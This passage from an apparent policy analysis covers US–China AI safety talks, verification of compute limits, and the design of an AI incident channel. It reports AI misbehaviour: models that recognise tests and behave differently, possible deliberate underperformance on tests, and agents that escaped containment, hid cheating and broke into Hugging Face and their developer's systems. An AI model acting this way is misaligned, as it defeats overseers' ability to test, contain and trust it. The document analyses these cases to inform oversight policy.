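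All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might have different concerns. Since January 2026, American rules have required certain chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan University reports that the requirement increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

A more international group reached similar conclusions after meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. It uses "areas of mutual interest" to mean research and information that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves. Its examples include risk thresholds, reports of serious incidents and some verification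 tools.

Cooperation between rivals on AI safety has been compared to that between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on air safety. The comparison works for accidents, since one crash can frighten passengers away from both companies' aircraft. It works less well for governments, because they may fear that a rival will use better AI to defeat them in a war.

Chinese and Western scientists have gone further in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. In Venice that September, they called for states to prepare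 jointly for AI emergencies and to fund independent research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked developers to give safety assurances and governments to set red lines that others could verify.

These statements show that scientists from both countries can agree on much more than their governments have. But they are weaker evidence than the number of meetings suggests, because many of the same people took part in more than one. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Andrew Yao, who works in China, signed statements from the dialogues and sit on the Singapore steering committee. Bengio is also one of Bucknall's co-authors.

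### Applying the tests

| Request | Does each side lose if the other fails? | Would it reveal how to build stronger models? | Can each side check? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping models from terrorists and criminals | Yes | Very little | Partly, by testing released models | Ask now |
| Ban on AI-aided biological weapons | Yes | No, though tests could reveal weapons knowledge | Hardly | Ask now, with practical measures attached |
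| Human control of nuclear decisions | Yes | No | Hardly | Ask both to repeat it in a common text |
| Human control of major military decisions | Partly | No | No | Define "major" and "control" first |
| Exchange of testing methods | Mostly | Some methods would | Yes | Ask now, starting with less sensitive tests |
| Protection of model weights against theft | Yes for criminals, no for each other's spies | Not if limited to general standards | Partly | Ask for a common minimum standard |
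| Limits on AI that improves AI | Yes, if people could lose control | Probably | Not yet | Agree on measurements first |
| Pause in frontier development | Only if both think the danger is great | No, though the checks might | Partly | Prepare the checks first |

**Terrorists and criminals.** Criminals could use a Chinese model to attack an American bank, or an American model to attack a Chinese one. Bessent focused on this kind of threat when he described the talks in May, promising a protocol to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University observes that this focus turned attention away from what the two states do themselves. A developer can explain how it vets customers and spots suspicious accounts without describing how it trained the model.

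Officials can test a rival's released model themselves by downloading it or opening an account and seeing whether it will help with an attack. But they cannot see who else is using it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that determined users can avoid detection by spreading their work over several accounts.

China would very probably refuse to stop publishing model weights. A sponsor could instead ask developers to test, before publication, what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm. Bengio and colleagues also recommend removing dangerous material from the training data, which they consider the hardest safeguard to undo once a model is published.

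**Biological weapons.** A pathogen designed with the help of AI would spread regardless of alliances, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*. The United States and China already belong to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. A ban on using AI to make these weapons would add little to the law, but both presidents could accept it easily. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system (Fluegel 2025, Carnegie Endowment). NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed the idea.

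The ban would be hard to check because a laboratory can be small and look like any other, so a sponsor should attach measures that are easier to observe. One is to have companies that make custom DNA screen their orders, which Bengio and colleagues want to see worldwide. A government could test the screening by placing dummy orders and counting how many get through.

**Nuclear and other military decisions.** Presidents Biden and Xi promised in Lima in 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither country will let the other inspect its command system, but neither gains much by handing that decision to a machine. There is precedent for helping a rival in this area. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Trump and Xi could restate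 the Lima promise in Miami and give up almost nothing.

In other military decisions, speed can win a battle. A commander whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones do not, so each side has a reason to cheat on a rule requiring approval. The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen is too vague for anyone to tell whether a side is cheating.

An exchange of testing methods is easy to check because each side receives the other's methods and can try them on its own models. Bucknall and colleagues see particular value in testing models in several languages, which requires knowledge that no single country has. The two sides could begin with multilingual or reliability tests and leave elicitation and weapons-related tests until later.

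They also share a newer difficulty, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI evaluator Apollo Research found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it could not judge whether the model was well aligned. Chinese testers probably need a solution as much as American ones do.

**Model weights.** If criminals stole the weights of a powerful closed model, both countries would be at risk. But each government might also like to have the other's weights, so neither would have much reason to trust a promise not to steal them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common security standards, which third parties could verify without seeing the weights, much as inspectors verify nuclear safeguards. Each company would keep its own arrangements secret. These standards would mainly protect against criminals, and they wouldn't protect models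 whose developers publish the weights.

**AI that improves AI** could harm people in both countries if it escaped control, but it could also give the first country to master it an enormous advantage. Developers use their most capable models internally before outsiders see them, and a report on how much research those models do would reveal how fast a company is moving. According to Bengio and colleagues, even the basic measurements do not exist yet. They want to track how companies divide research between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their controls, and whether automated safety work keeps up with automated capabilities work. Governments could agree now on what to measure, but they can't usefully agree on a limit until they have those measurements.

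ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both called for slower development. A pause would bind the two countries where they compete hardest. In the two-country game, mutual caution holds without trust only if both governments think a disaster would be very damaging, and Trump does not appear to think so. A pause would also need stricter checks than any other request here, and several of the tools for those checks do not exist yet. Research on those tools passes all three tests, so a sponsor who wants a pause should ask for the research first.

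### What the Security Council heard

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. France had called the meeting. It was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

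Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that in the summer's incidents AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. In the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He called for governments to license frontier AI.

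Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main risks. He argued that both were serious enough for the Security Council and should not be left only to economic or technology ministries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*). That is a criticism, perhaps unintended, of how Washington and Beijing handle the subject. His plan would move in stages from a bioweapons ban to a global alert system, with common standards for testing models.

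Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. According to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026), he urged developers not to build systems whose alignment and safety they could not adequately assure, or whose behavior they could not monitor. He also said no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else.

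Roytburg reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed, telling the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He also defended open models.

Amodei's order makes sense under the three tests because it starts with a promise that requires little sacrifice from either side and leaves the harder ones until governments can check them. Bengio's licences would be easier to adopt than they sound, because each government could license its own developers without showing a rival anything. But the rival could not tell whether a licence was granted after a serious test or as a favour.

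The governments' replies were less encouraging. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Fu Cong, China's ambassador, warned against forming technology cliques and making other countries take sides, and promoted open-source models. Neither statement rules out exchanging testing methods, but both make a common licensing system very unlikely.

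Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the United Kingdom would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. He wants a single set of global standards. Britain has promised more than the title of its prime minister's G20 article suggested, but it will need both the American and Chinese governments to agree.

### Whether strict rules favour rich companies

Roytburg raises an objection that applies to both Amodei and Altman. Their companies sell closed models, and a few well-funded developers can most easily afford extensive testing and verification. A licence that cost $50 million to obtain would have little effect on OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. It might also stop developers in poorer countries from competing.

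The objection is fair, but governments could design the rules to address it. They could pay for the tests, publish free testing software, or apply the strict rules only to models that exceed a set level of dangerous ability. Under the last option, a small company with a harmless model would be exempt from the strict rules, but one whose model could help make a pathogen would still have to meet them, because the harm to victims would not depend on the developer's size.

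Hugging Face depends on open models, so Delangue also has a commercial reason to oppose rules that would restrict them. Bengio, who has no frontier model to sell, asked for the strictest rules of the four.

Delangue's worry about concentrated power remains even if the rules are cheap to follow. A licensing office must decide who may build the most powerful systems, and large companies usually have more influence over such offices than small companies do. A sponsor could reduce this problem by asking only for tests and reports, which give nobody the power to refuse permission to build.

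### How one country could check another

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has asked for independent verification of AI safety instead of companies' own reports. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) describes this as the demand the industry has resisted most consistently. In 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines and a body to enforce them, but governments have not done so.

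Suppose two countries agree to notify each other before anyone trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (the basic calculations a chip performs). They could check each other's compliance in five ways.

In a **declaration**, each country lists its large data centres, the number of advanced chips in each, and its planned training runs. This needs no new technology, but China's fear of export controls is an obstacle. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but everyone can compare its figures with other evidence.

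A rival can check a country's declared chip count against sales records. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so their records give an independent total. If country B declares 100,000 chips but the records show 130,000 deliveries, it has to explain the other 30,000. Some may have broken or gone to another buyer, and some may be in a secret data centre. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines.

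The United States can count American chips fairly well, except for smuggled ones. It knows less about Chinese chips, which made up more than 41 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Computing power that companies rent in third countries is another gap. The Toda Peace Institute argues that any system that excludes much of the world will struggle with verification, and rented chips are a good example.

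Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and perhaps seal unused ones. Great rivals can accept each other's specialists, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War when they worked together on nuclear verification through the Joint Verification Experiment. Inspections of data centres are possible today if governments agree to them. But chips look the same whether they are training a frontier model or running a film recommendation system. Inspectors would need records or technical tools to tell the difference, and the owners would want to keep everything else secret.

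The Open Skies Treaty offers a way to limit what inspectors learn. Its members could fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Data-centre inspectors could likewise carry approved equipment that checks only a few agreed facts.

A chip, or a device attached to it, could produce a signed record of who ran what, where, and at what scale. Bengio and colleagues explain that such records could let another country check a promise without seeing the model or its data. But each side would have to trust the hardware. China already suspects that American chips contain backdoors, and the United States would be unlikely to rely on a record from a Huawei-designed chip. Owners could also tamper with the equipment.

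In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called these methods "nascent". In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published the same year, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They noted that some of the technology had not been built or properly tested. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed efficient design and installation as open problems. Even if a perfect new chip existed, old ones would stay in use for years, so a system covering most of a country's computing power is probably years away. Separate devices that fit existing chips might arrive sooner.

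**Intelligence.** Governments already watch each other through satellites, intercepted messages and informants, without needing permission. An engineer who reports a secret training run could reveal more than satellite photographs. But a government that accuses its rival may have to expose its source or ask other countries to take its word. Intelligence works best alongside declarations, because a secret site is much more suspicious once a country has declared that it has none.

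### How efficiency weakens these checks

The 30,000 unexplained chips matter because of what they could train:

operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, 30,000 chips do about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just under the agreed line of 10²⁶, which is also the threshold in the Biden administration's 2023 reporting rule, so an error of 30,000 chips might seem tolerable.

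It would not stay tolerable, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If a frontier model came to need only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the agreement would no longer cover it, and a country could train one on the 30,000 chips inspectors never found.

Hidden training becomes harder to detect each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 30,000 chips today would take 5,000 in a year and about 830 in two years. By then, inspectors who counted country B's 100,000 declared chips to within one percent could still miss 1,000, enough to train the model. A site with 830 chips might draw only about a megawatt of power, roughly as much as a large office building, so satellites would have little chance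 of picking it out.

Efficiency gains can also mislead analysts who use a model's abilities to estimate the size of the data centre that trained it. If they assume last year's methods, they may look for a much larger data centre than the one actually used and overlook the real one.

Developers use computing power for many experiments before they train a final model, so a limit on all the computing power a country uses for AI research would work better than a limit on single training runs. But it would also be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary commercial use.

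Governments could lower the line every year, but it would soon cover universities and small companies, adding more sites to inspect. Or they could base the line on what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network without help. That avoids counting chips but brings back the problem of models that recognise a test, and a developer could cheat by training a model to do badly on the tests. American and Chinese testers would have to agree on which results to believe, which is a practical reason to start exchanging testing methods well before either government is ready to accept a limit.

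## Setting up a channel for AI incidents

The United States and China announced an AI incident channel in September 2026, and each government's text covers it in one sentence. For the channel to work, officials have to agree on when to send a warning, and someone in the other government has to read it and know what to do.

### What the governments have published

Neither government has published a threshold for what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define the term, and Xinhua gives no definition for the Chinese side. Bessent came closest in New York when he said that incidents should affect national security, but he did not explain how the system would work, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.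 In a later speech, on 10 November, he described the channel as being for "serious incidents", The Straits Times reported.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would run the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government is known to have announced these details since. The trade negotiators may end up running the channel, since China's commerce ministry places the AI dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

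### Earlier warning arrangements

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph runner. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, who recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. The next year, the U.S. and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. It carried text, not speech, and operators tested it every hour.

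Leaders first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to its aid. Moscow only had to believe the message, which was useful because Soviet forces could see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They also promised advance notice of some missile launches. No accidental nuclear explosion has ever required such a warning, but the launches gave officials a routine reason to send notices. Ruhl suggests an AI version that would include notice of major training runs. Developers would probably resist giving that notice,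 since it would show a rival how fast they were moving.

The United States and China both belong to the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which followed the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet government did not announce the disaster for more than two days, and by then monitors in Sweden had picked up the radiation. The convention requires governments to give notice "forthwith" of a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another country. They must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and add details as they learn them. They must also name a contact point in advance.

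One weakness of the convention is that the government responsible for an accident judges whether the release is serious enough to report. In 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no other government reported one. Europeans at least knew from the monitors that something had happened, but there is no equivalent network to detect a stolen AI model.

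The American and Chinese presidents have had a secure phone link since 1998, and their armed forces have had a defence telephone link since 2008. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe how these and less formal contacts have performed:

| Year | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
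| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | The top American general reassured his counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan | Neither the defence secretary nor the top general could reach his counterpart |
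| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refused a call on the defence link |

In 2020 Beijing wanted to know what the Americans intended. In the other four cases it had a grievance, and not answering quickly was a way to show it. After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

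Freeman and McFarland give other reasons for the silence. Many Chinese officials think crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China, much as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese officials below the top leadership cannot safely talk to a foreign government until their leaders have agreed on a response, and reaching that agreement may take days.

An AI channel could work better than the military lines if most of its messages were useful to the receiver and carried no accusation. Beijing has good reason to read a warning that criminals are attacking banks with a stolen model. But if an American model damaged a Chinese hospital, Chinese leaders might well refuse an American call, as they refused Clinton's in 1999.

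### What counts as an incident, and who decides

Karson and Koh, two researchers at the think tank IAPS, give the fullest public design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, and so endangers life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response". This definition excludes a model that slowly becomes less reliable. It also excludes an attack that one state has clearly launched against the other, which they leave to other channels.

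This definition is easier to apply than Bessent's "national security". A government can call almost anything a matter of national security, and may then decide that it is too secret to share. The definition also depends mainly on what happened, so officials don't first have to agree on what anyone intended. A 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking depended partly on intent, and Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that neither government trusted the other to judge it.

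A case from the spring of 2026 shows how hard it is to decide what counts as an AI incident. Citing a CNN report, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) describes how an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst realized the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

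Huxiu treats this near miss as a cause of the channel, because CNN published its report two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made that connection, and Bessent was already planning AI talks in May. Karson and Koh's channel might not have covered the ship, since nobody was hurt and the case involved military action. The incident would fit better under the planned memorandum on military crises. But a Chinese captain who saw American troops approaching would want an explanation from any official who could give one.

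Somebody must also decide whether an event meets the definition. Huxiu reports that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether a threat was serious, and that China wanted equal terms. The sender will have to make the first judgement, since only it knows what has happened in its laboratories. The governments could agree on a list of examples beforehand, so that a failure to report would be harder to excuse. They could also let either side ask about something it has noticed, so that the channel does not depend entirely on each side reporting its own incidents.

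Karson and Koh would make the channel voluntary and limit it to communication. That would suit the Americans, who reject global governance of AI. But because the channel would be voluntary, a government could hide its worst incident without breaking any promise.

### How fast a warning must go and what it must contain

The existing defence link is too slow for AI incidents. Karson and Koh report that arranging a call takes 48 hours' notice. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July went from a first foothold to full control of several groups of computers in under 13 hours.

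A first message should therefore go within hours of a government learning of an incident, even if most of the details are missing. It could contain:

- what has happened so far and when it began
- whether it is still going on
- which kinds of systems are at risk
- signs by which others can recognise the same trouble
- the name of an official who can answer questions.

A fuller account could follow within three days. Under the 1986 convention, a government likewise sends a few basic facts first and more as it learns them. Neither message needs to explain how the model works or how it got past its safeguards.

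Written messages suit the Chinese system better than calls. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text line with a button for acknowledging receipt. A junior official in Beijing could confirm that a warning had arrived without replying on behalf of the government, and the leadership could take its time to answer.

### Who answers and what happens next

Karson and Koh propose that the State Department run the American side of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has testing agreements with the main developers. The State Department already hosts the centre that exchanges nuclear notices with Russia. For the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. They expect these four civilian bodies to be less exposed to political quarrels than the two militaries, whose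 contacts China has repeatedly cut off in protest.

Neither government has an obvious agency to run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and that officials with authority cannot assess the models. It lists nine American bodies with some role in the subject, including the Treasury. MacCarthy and Schonander want senior officials and technical experts to attend the AI talks together. The channel needs the same pairing on every shift, so that an expert who understands an alert can reach someone with the authority to act on it at any hour.

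Bessent could still oversee the channel, but its staff should not be trade negotiators, whose contacts might not outlast the truce.

After an alert, the receiving side would acknowledge it, look for the same signs at home and ask questions. The sender would report when the danger had passed. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also want the two sides to review each incident. Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers hold regular talks about safety at sea. They would include industry representatives in the AI dialogue. A Singaporean researcher told Lim and Kok that the official plan lacked such representatives.

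The channel also needs routine messages, or the first real alert may reach staff who have forgotten the procedure. Software flaws would be a good subject. Kimmel asked seven former American officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve topics for an AI dialogue. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. A monthly notice about repaired flaws would help both countries and keep the staff in practice.

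### How companies' reports reach the government

A government cannot warn anyone about an incident that a company has not reported. In the United States, California and New York have the clearest reporting requirements. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and that New York gives them about 72 hours to report. China's rules also call for rapid reporting of serious incidents.

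| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | State emergency services office | State financial regulator |

California requires companies to report an incident within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Otherwise it allows 15 days, twelve more than New York. That gives a company time to investigate carefully, but it is too long for the report to serve as a warning. Even New York's 72 hours is slow, because agents can take over a company's computers in half a day.

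Both reporting deadlines start only when the developer knows about the incident, and the reports go to state offices that have no role in foreign policy. California's office may pass a report on to the federal government but does not have to. The simplest improvement would be to have developers send a short first notice to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the same time as they alert their own senior managers. The center could then help the State Department decide whether the Chinese government needed to know.

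Companies already share some warnings with each other. A presentation published by NIST, the American standards institute, describes how the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has no part in mandatory incident reporting, so a government that relied on it could easily miss an incident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

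Agents that OpenAI was training attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. At that point, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

| Date | What people knew | Warning to Beijing? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | OpenAI's agents had caused an outage in the company's own systems | No, but a report to Washington would have helped |
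| About 11–13 July | Hugging Face had found an intruder and was driving it out | Not yet, though Washington could have asked Beijing what it knew |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it | Yes, a short alert the same day |
| 19 July | OpenAI found that its agents had broken into more of its own systems | Yes, within hours and before the investigation finished |
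| 20 July | OpenAI realised that the same agents had attacked Hugging Face | Yes, an update naming the source |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its responsibility | Only answers to questions |

Whether an alert was strictly required depends on the threshold. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Under Karson and Koh's definition, that damage probably did not call for an urgent large-scale response. American officials could also have decided that it did not threaten national security.

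But on 16 July nobody could be sure the damage would stay small. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and altered models on its site could have spread to users in many countries, including China. If the threshold had required proven harm, Washington would have stayed silent until a warning was of little use. The governments should set a threshold that includes incidents that could plausibly cause serious harm across borders, as the nuclear convention does.

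The alert of 16 July would have had to come from the American government, perhaps through the State Department. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack without knowing who was responsible. An official could have told Beijing in writing that an unidentified AI agent had broken into an American company, and described the signs to look for. The official could also have asked whether Chinese companies had seen anything similar. Because the culprit was unknown, some Americans might have suspected China.

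OpenAI was no better informed that day. According to Willison, it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it had been affected. It learned the truth on 20 July, when it asked for help cancelling stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

If New York's law had been in force and had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it. California's usual deadline would have fallen on 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, so neither deadline would have led to earlier disclosure. Most of the delay came from the eleven days when OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Governments that want early warnings should therefore press developers to monitor their agents more closely as well as report sooner.

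California's law might not have required a report. It covers a loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed at length whether it did.

### Objections to the channel

A warning about an AI incident can reveal the sender's weaknesses. If Washington told Beijing that a model had broken into a power company, Chinese intelligence would learn that the company was vulnerable and perhaps that others were too. The sender can reduce this risk by describing only the effects and signs of the attack, and by withholding details of the flaw until engineers have fixed it. Some risk would remain, and a government will sometimes decide that staying silent is safer. Silence is reasonable when the incident is confined to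 one country, but much less so when the same attack is about to hit the other country's hospitals.

A government could also use the channel to mislead. It might order a cyberattack and then report that an AI system had escaped, or send a false alarm to make its rival shut down useful systems. Karson and Koh would therefore keep questions of blame out of the channel, so that the receiver could accept a message without accepting the excuse in it. The receiver would also check the warning against its own evidence. Repeated lies would soon make the channel useless to the liar too, though a government planning one large deception might not care.

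A third objection is that the channel offers false comfort, and the record of the older US–China lines supports this objection most. American officials might count on a warning that never comes, or take silence as proof that nothing is wrong. Politicians might also use the channel as a reason not to regulate developers. In Lim and Kok's article, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University partly answers the objection by saying that the two sides need only recognise that they share certain weaknesses, and don't have to trust each other first. Karson and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which suggests that China takes the danger seriously.

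None of this guarantees that anyone will answer in a crisis. Each government should keep its defences as strong as they would be without the channel, and test the line often enough to notice early if the other side has stopped replying. Even a channel that worked only for accidents and crimes, when neither government was angry with the other, would have been useful in July 2026.

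## Judging whether a summit outcome has effect

A summit outcome has an effect if it leads a government to do something it would not otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that directly, but outsiders can check whether the text promises anything and, later, whether the governments kept their promises.

### Telling a commitment from a phrase

If the leaders in Miami want to mention AI incidents, they could write "We welcome efforts to improve communication about AI incidents", which would commit them to nothing. They could instead write "Each member will name a contact for AI incidents by 31 March 2027", and in April a journalist could ask each government for the name.

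| Question | Wording that passes | Wording that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the verb bind? | "We will name a contact" | "We welcome efforts to name contacts" |
| Does the text name who must act? | "Each member's finance ministry" | "Relevant stakeholders" |
| Is there a date? | "By 31 March 2027" | "In due course" |
| Is there money or staff? | "Two officials on duty at all hours" | "Within existing resources" |
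| Must anyone report back? | "Sherpas will publish the list before the next summit" | "We remain engaged" |
| Do all parties use the same wording? | One agreed text, or two that match | A claim in one government's readout |

The University of Toronto Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) has the most detailed rules on verbs. It defines a commitment as a public, collective promise of future action that is specific enough to measure. "Will", "pledge" and "agree" normally count. "Support" and "encourage" count in some contexts, while "welcome", "note" and "look forward to" do not. By that standard, the finance ministers in Asheville made no commitment when they said they looked forward to the FSB's finished AI practices for banks.

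A commitment without a deadline is hard to judge, even years later. In Pittsburgh in 2009, G20 leaders promised to phase out fossil-fuel subsidies over the "medium term" without naming a year. The Toronto researchers took this to mean five or six years and applied a stricter standard after 2014, but a finance minister could have chosen a later year and claimed to be on schedule.

Some evidence suggests that these details matter. *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) lists features that Kirton's colleagues associate with better follow-through, including short deadlines for climate commitments, self-monitoring for gender equality, and strong verbs for economic policy and energy. But governments may simply attach dates and strong verbs to things they already intend to do.

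The G20 also has several ways to report on its commitments. T20 Brasil, a network of think tanks that advised the Brazilian presidency, mentions yearly self-assessments, monitoring by bodies such as the World Trade Organization, and peer reviews of fossil-fuel subsidies. It lists the number and complexity of these instruments as one of the obstacles to compliance, so one short public report on AI would probably be more useful than another reporting system.

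Checking whether governments use matching words matters most for bilateral summits, but it also distinguishes a G20 consensus text, such as the energy ministers' in Houston, from a chair's statement, such as the one from Asheville.

A promise can pass every test on the checklist and still be trivial, such as an agreement by every member to fund a leaflet on AI by March and report on it in June. The checklist shows whether anyone can hold a government to its promise, but it doesn't measure whether the promise is worth having.

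### How the Toronto group scores governments

The G20 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals coordinated from Toronto, has published compliance reports since the first leaders' summits. Its analysts list the commitments in a declaration, choose some of them, and search public sources for what each member did before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. The group averages the scores and converts them:

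percentage = 50 × (average score + 1)

For example, the analysts gave ten members +1, nine members 0 and one member −1 for a 2021 promise on AI. The average is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45, which becomes 73 percent. A result of 50 percent could mean that every government did part of what it promised, so it does not show that half the governments complied.

The G20 Research Group scored 13 of the 174 commitments that leaders made in Rio de Janeiro in 2024, and none of those 13 was about AI. It chooses commitments that are important, cover the breadth of the agenda, reflect the host's priorities and allow comparison with other years. It also prefers commitments that governments can act on measurably within a year. These criteria are sensible, but the sample is not random, so the average score may not represent the other 161 commitments.

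| Subject | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects, Rio summit | 70% | 13 commitments |
| All subjects, long-run average | 71% | 447 assessments |
| Fiscal policy, Rio summit | 83% | One commitment |
| Macroeconomic policy, long-run average | 81% | 40 assessments |
| Financial regulation, long-run average | 76% | 24 assessments, the latest of a 2018 commitment |
| Digital platforms, Rio summit | 79% | One commitment |
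| Digital subjects, long-run average | 75% | 19 assessments, the latest of 2021 commitments |
| AI governance talks, New Delhi summit 2023 | 100% | One commitment |
| G20 AI Principles, Rome summit 2021 | 73% | One commitment |

Finance scores above average, which fits the members' opinion. In the review by the South African Presidency (2025), members widely regarded the G20 as highly effective on financial policy, macroeconomic policy and tax. But the score for financial regulation covers no commitments made after 2018, so it is little help in assessing the recent delays to the Basel rules.

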